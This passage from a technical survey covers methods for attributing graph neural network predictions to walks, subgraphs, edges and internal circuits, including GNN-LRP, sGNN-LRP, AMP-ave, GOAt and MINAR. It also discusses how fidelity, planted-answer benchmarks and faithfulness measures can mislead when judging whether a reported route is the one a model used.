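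Constant terms, which most trained networks have, cause a different problem. For the threshold function $\max(0, a+b-1)$, GNN-GI gives each neighbour a score of 1, as Input×Gradient does, although the output is 1. The LRP rule leaves the constant out of the denominator and gives each neighbour ½. For the ceiling, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole output comes from the constant, so both methods give each neighbour a score of 0.

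Schnake and colleagues justify the LRP rule with a separate approximation at each neuron, and they acknowledge that GNN-LRP doesn't correspond to a single formula. They argue for it on practical grounds, because gradients become noisy in deep networks. In one test, they added nodes to an empty graph in the order suggested by each explanation and averaged the output over the additions. For a GIN trained on synthetic graphs, GNN-LRP scored 3.92, GNNExplainer 3.81 and GNN-GI 3.23. For a GCN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, GNNExplainer was slightly ahead of GNN-LRP (20.23 to 20.05). These results support choosing $\gamma$ above zero, but they are only indirect evidence about walks because the test measures how well the methods order nodes.

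### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

GNN-LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the network's depth. For a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people and a four-layer network, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* estimates that scoring all walks would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

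Schnake and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to score walks between groups of nodes first and then look inside the most relevant groups. The other is to stop following a walk backwards once its relevance falls below a threshold. Both can miss walks whose relevance scores cancel out, as xPath's search can.

Analysts often want the total relevance of a group of nodes, such as a nitro group, rather than a list of walks. Schnake and colleagues define the relevance of a subgraph $S$ as the summed relevance of all walks that stay inside it. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* shows how to compute this sum without listing the walks. The method, sGNN-LRP, passes relevance backwards as before, but at each layer it adds up the relevance arriving from all the nodes in $S$.

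This works because walks share their later steps. In the square, the subgraph of s, a and t has three walks that reach t through a, and their sum is (27 + 9 + 18)/3 × 1/3 = 6. Two more stay at t in the last layer, and their sum is (9 + 18)/3 × 1/3 = 3, so the total is 9. The number of steps falls from the order of $|S|^L$ to $L|S|^2$, which for five nodes and ten layers is a drop from about ten million to 250.

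The total of 9 is also the output after deleting b with the other weights fixed. In a linear network, then, subgraph relevance equals the output of running the network on the subgraph. In a ReLU network the two can differ, because sGNN-LRP uses the neuron values from the full graph, while deletion can switch units on or off.

The measured times for subgraphs of five nodes show how much the method saves:

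| Dataset and network | Listing all walks | sGNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif, GIN with 3 layers | 0.22 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| BA-2Motif, GIN with 5 layers | 6.1 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| BA-2Motif, GIN with 7 layers | 142 seconds | 0.010 seconds |
| Graph-SST2, GCN with 3 layers | 316 seconds | 0.030 seconds |

The same paper also proposes counting walks that leave the subgraph, but multiplying a walk's contribution by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each visit to an outside node. Walks entirely outside the subgraph don't count. On BA-2Motif, where the nodes outside the motif are random, the best value of $\alpha$ was close to 0. On molecules and sentences, a larger value sometimes gave a better node ordering. With the best $\alpha$ for each method, sGNN-LRP outperformed the other explainers in six of eight comparisons. The experiments didn't produce a general rule for choosing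 $\alpha$.

### Searching for the strongest walks

Finding the most relevant walks is harder than adding them up. It is easiest at the level of single neurons, where a walk consists of a node and a neuron in each layer and its relevance is a product of numbers. If all the factors are positive, the best way to continue from a neuron doesn't depend on how the walk got there. A search can therefore work through the layers one at a time and store only the best continuation from each neuron.

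Negative factors break this rule because two of them multiply to a positive number. *Relevant Walk Search* uses a search called EMP-neu, which first finds the walk with the largest absolute relevance. It then groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first diverge from that walk, finds the best one in each group, and repeats this until it has enough walks with positive relevance. The search is exact and runs in polynomial time.

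With 32 neurons per node, a single walk between nodes through three layers combines 32⁴, or about a million, neuron-level walks. Many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a strong walk between nodes, so the strongest neuron-level walk may not be part of the strongest walk between nodes.

At the node level, the best continuation of a walk can depend on where the walk began. Suppose three roads each bring one car to a junction and a fourth brings two bikes. Cars leave by one exit and bikes by another, and both exits lead to the target. The strongest walk carries the two bikes. But a search that works backwards from the target and stores only one exit for the junction will compare the three cars with the two bikes and choose the exit for cars, so it returns a walk with a score of 1 instead of 2.

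AMP-ave, the node-level search in the same paper, is subject to this risk because it treats all the neurons of a node as passing relevance back to the previous node in similar proportions, which is false at the junction. On four datasets, the average cosine similarity between these proportions and their mean was above 0.8. Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with exhaustive searches on ten graphs per dataset, using small graphs because exhaustive search isn't feasible on large ones. Its accuracy was generally good for $\gamma \ge 0.2$ and low for $\gamma = 0$. In the epidemic graph, AMP-ave took 0.14 seconds to find the top walk and 86 seconds to find the top 1,000.

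He and Mishne see AMP-ave as a version of the classic longest-path algorithm and propose a search that they describe as exact. Finding the longest path is very hard in a graph with cycles, because the algorithm has to remember which nodes it has already visited. The computation graph has no cycles, since every edge leads to the next layer and a second visit to a node is a visit to a different copy. The search can therefore move backwards from the target, one layer at a time, and process each layer edge once. Its running time is

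$$O\big(L\,(|V|+|E|)\;\mu(p)\big)$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges, $p$ is the largest number of neurons per node, and $\mu(p)$ is the time needed to multiply two matrices of that size. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, $|V|+|E|$ is 6,000, while the original bound for AMP-ave contains $|V|^2$, or a million. He and Mishne show that the tighter bound also applies to AMP-ave, so the new search is not necessarily faster.

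For each copy of a node, the search stores one continuation and the product of the derivative matrices along it. It chooses the continuation with the highest score for the node's actual state. A walk's reported score is therefore exact, but the choice of walk can still be wrong. At the junction, the state is three cars and two bikes, so this search also chooses the exit for cars. The longest-path argument is valid if each node's state is a single number and all factors are positive, but not in general for states with several numbers.

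Still, the new search may be more accurate in practice. In an infection experiment with known routes, it recovered 99% of the routes, compared with 91% for AMP-ave. However, both methods used the equivalent of $\gamma = 0$, and Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave to be inaccurate at that setting.

### Edge scores from the same walks

The sum over walks also explains why layerwise gradients equal layerwise occlusion scores in a linear network, as He and Mishne prove. A walk uses exactly one edge in each layer, so if $\omega$ is the switch of one layer edge, the output has the form $A\omega + B$, where $A$ is the sum of all walks through that edge. The gradient with respect to $\omega$ and the drop in output when $\omega$ goes from 1 to 0 are therefore both $A$.

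The equivalence does not hold if one switch controls the same edge in every layer. In the square, removing the self-loop of t from both layers eliminates the walks a–t–t, b–t–t and t–t–t, which contribute 1, 2 and 2, so the output falls by 5. The gradient is 7, because t–t–t uses the switch twice and so contributes $2\omega^2$, whose derivative at $\omega=1$ is 4.

In *GOAt*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) divide each walk's contribution equally among its factors. They reason that in a product such as $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$, where each $A$ is 1 if an edge exists and 0 if it doesn't, removing any of the three edges makes the product zero, so each edge gets 10/3. An edge's score is the sum of its shares in all the products that contain it.

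In the square, the edge from a to t belongs to four walks whose contributions total 7. Each walk contains one other edge, so GOAt's principle gives the edge from a to t half of that total, 3.5. For a linear network whose features are treated as constants, these scores are the exact Shapley values of the edges under message suppression, because each walk is a joint effect of its edges and the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally.

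GOAt starts with a complete decomposition, but it then adds up the shares, which merges the routes again. In the traffic example where cars and bikes use opposite exits in networks A and B, each of the four roads gets ½ in both networks. He and Mishne prove that, before GOAt corrects for ReLU units and constants, its shares are GNN-GI scores of neuron-level walks divided by the number of factors.

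These corrections involve another convention, in which Lu and colleagues count each ReLU unit's ratio of output to input as another factor in the product. The ratio is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. In a three-layer GCN with a two-layer classifier, a full product has eight variable factors (four of these ratios, three edge weights and one feature), so half of the credit first goes to the ratios. GOAt then divides each ratio's credit equally among all the edges and non-zero features that could have affected that unit, regardless of how much they did. For networks with constants, it also subtracts the credit for units that would be active even without any input. The final scores add up to the change in output between the full input and an empty one, but an edge can get credit from walks that don't use it.

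### Randomised parameters

Gui and colleagues object that methods like GNN-LRP can fail parameter-randomisation tests. In these tests, an analyst replaces some or all of the trained weights with random ones and explains the network again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. In work on image classifiers that He and Mishne cite, some gradient and decomposition methods behaved much like edge detectors, so their explanations could look convincing without describing the model.

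The objection does not apply to the exact decomposition of a linear network, because each walk's score contains every weight along the walk, and changing any of these weights changes the score.

It is more plausible for GNN-LRP with a large $\gamma$. For the unit that computes $\max(0, p-q)$, a very large $\gamma$ gives almost all the relevance to $p$. It would do the same if the weights were 5 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, provided the unit stays active. The similarity that makes AMP-ave accurate also supports this concern. If every neuron of a node passed relevance back in the same proportions, the division at earlier layers would depend only on how much relevance the node received, not on which of its neurons received it. Randomising the later layers would then leave the earlier part of the explanation unchanged. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is well short of this extreme, so this is a possible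 weakness, but the argument doesn't establish that GNN-LRP fails.

An explanation that stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones doesn't always mean the method has failed. If only one walk leads from a source to the target, every correct method will report that walk, whether the weights are trained or random. A fair test would use graphs with several competing walks from source to target and check whether their ranking changes when the weights do.

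### Circuits inside the network

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) also traces connected routes from input to output, but between the network's neurons. It adapts edge attribution patching, a technique developed to find circuits in language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

The simplest way to find a circuit is to remove one connection between neurons at a time and record how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates all these changes together from a normal input and a corrupted one. In MINAR, the corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges but different features. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

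$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are the values of neuron $i$ at graph node $v$ for the normal and the corrupted input, $\mathcal{L}_v$ measures the difference between the two outputs at $v$, and $\psi_j$ is neuron $j$. As with layerwise gradients, a derivative replaces a separate removal for each connection. MINAR then averages the scores over many graphs and takes the absolute value. To build a circuit, it starts with the highest-scoring connections and adds the best complete path from input to output through each of them.

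He, Jenne and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network that computes shortest distances from a starting node. Theory predicts that a network trained this way will learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance using its neighbours' distances, and that ten parameters are enough. MINAR found these ten among 18,240 connections. The circuit alone had a test loss of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network, and removing the circuit raised the loss to about 21,871.

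A second network had to predict both the distance to each node and whether the node was reachable. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections, which showed that the network had learned a shortcut for predicting reachability. The network multiplied its internal distance estimate by a negative weight and added a constant, instead of running a separate search. Its test accuracy on reachability was 100%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

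These circuits link components of the model, not nodes of the graph. A graph neural network applies the same neurons at every node, so MINAR keeps one copy of each neuron and averages the connection scores over the nodes. In the square, the routes s–a–t and s–b–t use the same weights, so a single circuit describes both and can't show which relay carried more of the signal. Averaging can also hide a connection if its scores at different nodes cancel out.

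He and colleagues average this way because they want a circuit that holds across graphs. EMP-neu identifies both the nodes and the neurons at every layer, but only for one prediction at a time.

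## How to test whether a reported route is the one the model used

xPath, FlowX and AMP-ave all return routes, but most comparisons of such methods score a part of the graph instead. The usual measure is fidelity. Gui and colleagues use two versions:

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus E), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(E)$$

Here $f$ is the output for the predicted class, $G$ is the whole graph and $E$ is the set of edges in the explanation. A high Fidelity+ means removing the explanation damages the prediction, and a low Fidelity− means the explanation alone preserves it. To compute either, the evaluator must first convert the list of walks into a list of edges. Gui and colleagues score each edge by summing the scores of all the walks that use it.

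### What fidelity restores

In the traffic example, network A sends cars from v₁ through the crossing v₂ to v₃, and bikes from v₅ through v₂ to v₄. A correct explanation lists these two walks. An explanation that instead lists v₁–v₂–v₄ and v₅–v₂–v₃ is wrong, because those walks carry nothing, but it uses the same four roads. Keeping only those roads preserves the whole output of 2, and removing them lowers it to 0, so the wrong explanation gets the best possible score on both measures.

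This happens because an edge carries every walk that passes over it, including walks that the explanation left out. If five reported walks enter a node by five different edges and leave by five others, restoring those ten edges restores 25 walks. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to merging xPath's paths into a subgraph.

Low fidelity can still count against an explanation. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on BA-Shapes, a dataset of house-shaped motifs attached to a random graph, by giving networks only the highest-scoring edges. The predicted label changed for 19% of nodes with GNNExplainer and 18% with PGExplainer. For those nodes, the selected edges were not enough to produce the original prediction, whatever routes they contained.

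### Selected walks in a changing graph

The conflict between walks that share an edge is easier to see when a graph changes over time. Methods such as the one in *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* attribute a changed prediction to paths. A natural test of the selected walks would start from the old graph, give only those walks their new weights, and check how close the output comes to the new graph's output.

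Selected walks can't always be merged into a computation that the network could carry out. Suppose a relay a receives 3 from s and 1 from p, and the weight of its edge to t rises from 1 to 2. The output rises from 4 to 8, and the walk s–a–t accounts for 3 of the 4 additional units. If an explanation selects only this walk, the test should apply the new weight to the contribution from s and the old weight to the one from p, which gives 6 + 1 = 7. But s–a–t and p–a–t use the same edge from a to t in the same layer, and that edge can have only one weight. The old weight gives 4 and the new weight gives 8, so neither produces 7.

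On a fixed graph, the shared edge must be on to keep the selected walk and off to remove the other walk. Fidelity resolves this conflict by switching the edge on for both. Doing the same in the changing graph would give 8, which includes p's share as well as the explanation's. Scoring layer edges instead of walks makes the test well defined again, because each edge can be given its new weight separately, but the routes no longer get separate scores.

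### The infection experiment

Another approach is to train a network on a task with known routes and count how often an explanation method finds them. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) introduced a task of this kind, in which a network predicts who will be ill after a disease has spread one step. He, Rafiey and colleagues use a later version with longer routes.

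The graphs used by He and colleagues are random, with 1,000 nodes and a 0.4% chance of an edge between any two nodes, so a node has about four incoming edges on average. Fifty nodes are infected and the rest are healthy. For each node, the network predicts the length of the shortest directed path from an infected node. There are six classes, from 0 (the node is infected) to 5 (at least five steps away). The network has four layers, sums its messages and uses ReLU. It was trained on four graphs and made no errors on a fifth, which was the one used for the explanations.

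The test excluded targets in the last class, which have no correct path, and targets with more than one correct path. On the rest, the longest-path search recovered 99.07% of the correct paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. Their average running times were 8.12 and 8.18 seconds, respectively. Both recovery rates are far above chance, because roughly 4⁴ = 256 four-step walks lead to a typical target.

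However, a network's choice between relays matters most where several paths are available, and the experiment leaves those targets out. Treating each neighbourhood in such a graph as a random tree gives a rough estimate of how many there are:

| Steps from the nearest infected node | Share of all nodes | Share of these with one shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 90% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% |
| 3 | 31% | 26% |
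| 4 | 6% | 13% |

By this estimate, the experiment covers only about half of the targets that are one to four steps from an infection, and four fifths of those it covers are within two steps. The 99.07% is good evidence that the search can follow a single route through a trained network, but it provides no evidence about whether the search identifies which of two valid routes the network used, or detects that it used both.

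When several routes are valid, the correct answer isn't obvious. Baldassarre and Azizpour discuss networks that take the maximum of their neighbours' messages, where only one of two infected neighbours may determine the result. Naming only that neighbour describes the computation correctly but omits the other, which would have led to the same prediction. They recommend crediting every neighbour whose message would have produced a similar prediction had it been the maximum. This identifies the messages that would have been enough for the prediction, rather than those the network used.

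### Retrieving planted traffic flows

Gui and colleagues built a dataset called BA-Traffic to test whether explanation methods can find planted flows. It contains 2,000 road maps, each with 20 intersections and 19 roads. The intersection with the most roads is congested. Three flows cross it, either two car flows and one bike flow or one car flow and two bike flows. The network predicts whether there are more car flows or bike flows. Both a GCN and a GIN reached 100% accuracy.

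The measure, full recall sparsity, is 1 minus the share of flows that must be selected from the top of a method's ranking to include all the planted ones. A method that puts the three planted flows at the top of a list of 100 would score 97%. For methods that score edges or nodes, Gui and colleagues convert the planted flows into edges and calculate the share of edges instead. Flow-based methods found the planted flows with high sparsity, edge-based methods needed a larger share of the graph, and node-based methods were relatively weak.

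Part of this difference comes from the measure. If every road runs both ways, a map has 38 one-way edges and at least 74 two-step walks. Three flows that share no edges use six of the 38 edges, so a perfect edge ranking scores 84%. A perfect flow ranking selects three of at least 74 walks and scores 96% or more. The comparison among flow-based methods is fairer because they all rank the same units. A stricter test would check whether a planted flow outranks the walk that takes the same first road but a different second one.

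The label is another problem because it depends on how many flows of each type there are, not on where they go. If the features on the roads into the intersection are enough to count the flows, a network can predict every label correctly without using the roads out of it. An explanation method that reported only the first half of each flow would then describe that network correctly but fail the test.

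### When the planted answer is not the model's evidence

Planted answers for subgraphs have the same weakness. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the planted answer. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this on BA-Shapes, where a network has to predict whether a node is the top, a shoulder or the bottom of a five-node house, or outside any house. The planted explanation is the whole house. They gave a three-layer GCN different parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its prediction, where a lower value means more certainty:

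| What the network receives | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the network was barely more confident when given the house than when given the target node alone. For left shoulder nodes, it predicted correctly in nearly all cases whether it was given the whole house, only the square or only the triangle. An explainer that returned the square would get a lower score for omitting the roof, although the prediction may not have depended on the roof.

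Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend searching for the motif with the lowest entropy and treating it as the correct answer. This would remove unnecessary parts and identify what is enough for the prediction. But if the square and the triangle are each enough, the search doesn't show which of them the network relied on in the full graph.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some evidence in favour of testing against planted answers. It scored explanations by whether they were necessary and sufficient for the prediction. On three datasets with known answers, including BA-Shapes, these scores correlated strongly with how well the explanations matched the known answer. The two kinds of test therefore tend to favour the same explainers, which is reassuring for comparisons of subgraphs. However, neither kind tests routes, so both could miss a wrong route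 even when they agree.

If a model is perfectly accurate on a controlled task, the planted answer is more likely to match the evidence the model used. When an infection target has a single shortest path of three steps, cutting any edge of that path changes the correct answer, so a network that is right on every possible graph must respond to each of those edges. The network that He and colleagues trained was right about all 1,000 nodes of a graph it had not seen, so it probably responds to each of those edges too.

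This argument depends on the task as well as the model's accuracy. In BA-Traffic, a perfectly accurate network might ignore half of each planted route. On BA-Shapes, several motifs are enough, and the GCN that Gui and colleagues trained classified only 90.29% of the nodes correctly. Even in the infection task, the path is only part of the evidence, because the label "three steps" also requires that no node within two steps is infected, and a path from an infected node can't show that.

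*Zorro* (2021) describes the lack of ground-truth explanations as a dilemma with no clear solution, and so combines three kinds of test: comparison with planted answers, measures computed on real graphs without known answers, and retraining after removing parts of the input. Each relies on different simplifying assumptions, so agreement between them is more convincing than a good result on one.

### Faithfulness measures can disagree

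Tests without planted answers usually measure faithfulness, which has two sides. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph leaves the output alone, and necessary if changing the explanation alters it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common measures all fit one template:

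$$\mathrm{Suf} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

The function $d$ measures how far the prediction for the altered graph $G'$ is from the original prediction. Sampling $G'$ from $p_R$ alters only the part of the graph outside the explanation, as in Fidelity−, while sampling from $p_C$ alters only the explanation, as in Fidelity+.

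Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, the choice of alterations can change an explanation's score by the full range of the scale. In one experiment, they scored the sufficiency of explanations from networks that select their own explanatory subgraph. The network GSAT led the network LECI by 84 to 82 when the test only removed random edges, but LECI led by 81 to 78 when the test could also swap in the irrelevant part of another graph. These gaps are close to the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

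Some necessity measures don't detect irrelevant edges in an explanation. Fidelity+ removes the whole explanation, so adding edges that the network doesn't use leaves the score unchanged. A variant called robust Fidelity+ has a similar problem. It deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of deleting a relevant edge doesn't depend on how many irrelevant ones surround it. When GSAT's explanations grew from 30% to 90% of the edges, robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

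The remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from every explanation. If the test deletes one edge at random, it removes the only relevant edge half the time in an explanation of two edges, but only 5% of the time in an explanation of twenty. With a fixed number of deletions, the score for the larger explanations fell from 54 to 34. For routes, an evaluator should likewise fix the number of reported walks in advance, because otherwise a method could pad its list with unused walks without penalty.

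Perfect faithfulness is not a useful goal either. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if every change inside it affects the output and no change outside it does. They consider injective networks, which keep different inputs distinct. When such a network with $L$ layers makes a prediction for a node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within $L$ hops of that node, whatever weights the network has learned. A useful test therefore has to measure how much a route affects the output, not only whether it does.

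### A procedure for testing one route

A direct test of a route must leave the other walks that use its edges intact. Removing a layer edge breaks every walk that uses it, but an analyst with access to the network's internal states can instead compute a second version of a relay's state and send it along only one edge. The procedure has four steps.

1. **State the intervention.** Specify the source, the relays in order and the output to measure, preferably the score before the softmax. Say what replaces the blocked signal and whether normalisation and attention weights stay fixed. Di Mauro and colleagues' results show that this last choice can change which ranking wins. If the claim concerns a path and not a single walk, list the walks that belong to it.

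2. **Block the reported route alone.** To block s–a–t, recompute the state of a without the message from s, and send this version to t only. All other nodes still receive the original state of a. With more layers, carry the altered state forward along the route, one relay at a time. In network A, blocking v₁–v₂–v₃ in this way removes the cars on their way to v₃ and leaves the bikes alone, so the output falls from 2 to 1.

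3. **Block matched alternatives.** Choose walks with the same source, target and number of steps, ideally ones that share edges with the reported route, before looking at their scores. In network A, v₁–v₂–v₄ is a good match. Blocking it leaves the output at 2, which shows that the cars took the other exit. If no alternative exists, the test can show that the signal matters, but not that the model favoured this route over another.

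4. **Check joint removals.** Block the reported route and each important alternative together, and compare the result with the separate effects.

The fourth step matters because a single blocked route can have a misleading effect in a nonlinear network. Suppose the output is 1 and falls to 0 when both the reported route and an alternative are blocked. The separate drops distinguish four simple cases:

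| How the network uses the routes | Drop without the reported route | Drop without the alternative | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reported route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, added together | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This procedure would suit the infection targets with several shortest paths. Two infected nodes at the same distance give the same label as one, so either path might well be enough for the network's prediction. Blocking one path at a time would then suggest that neither matters, and only blocking both together would show that the prediction depends on them.
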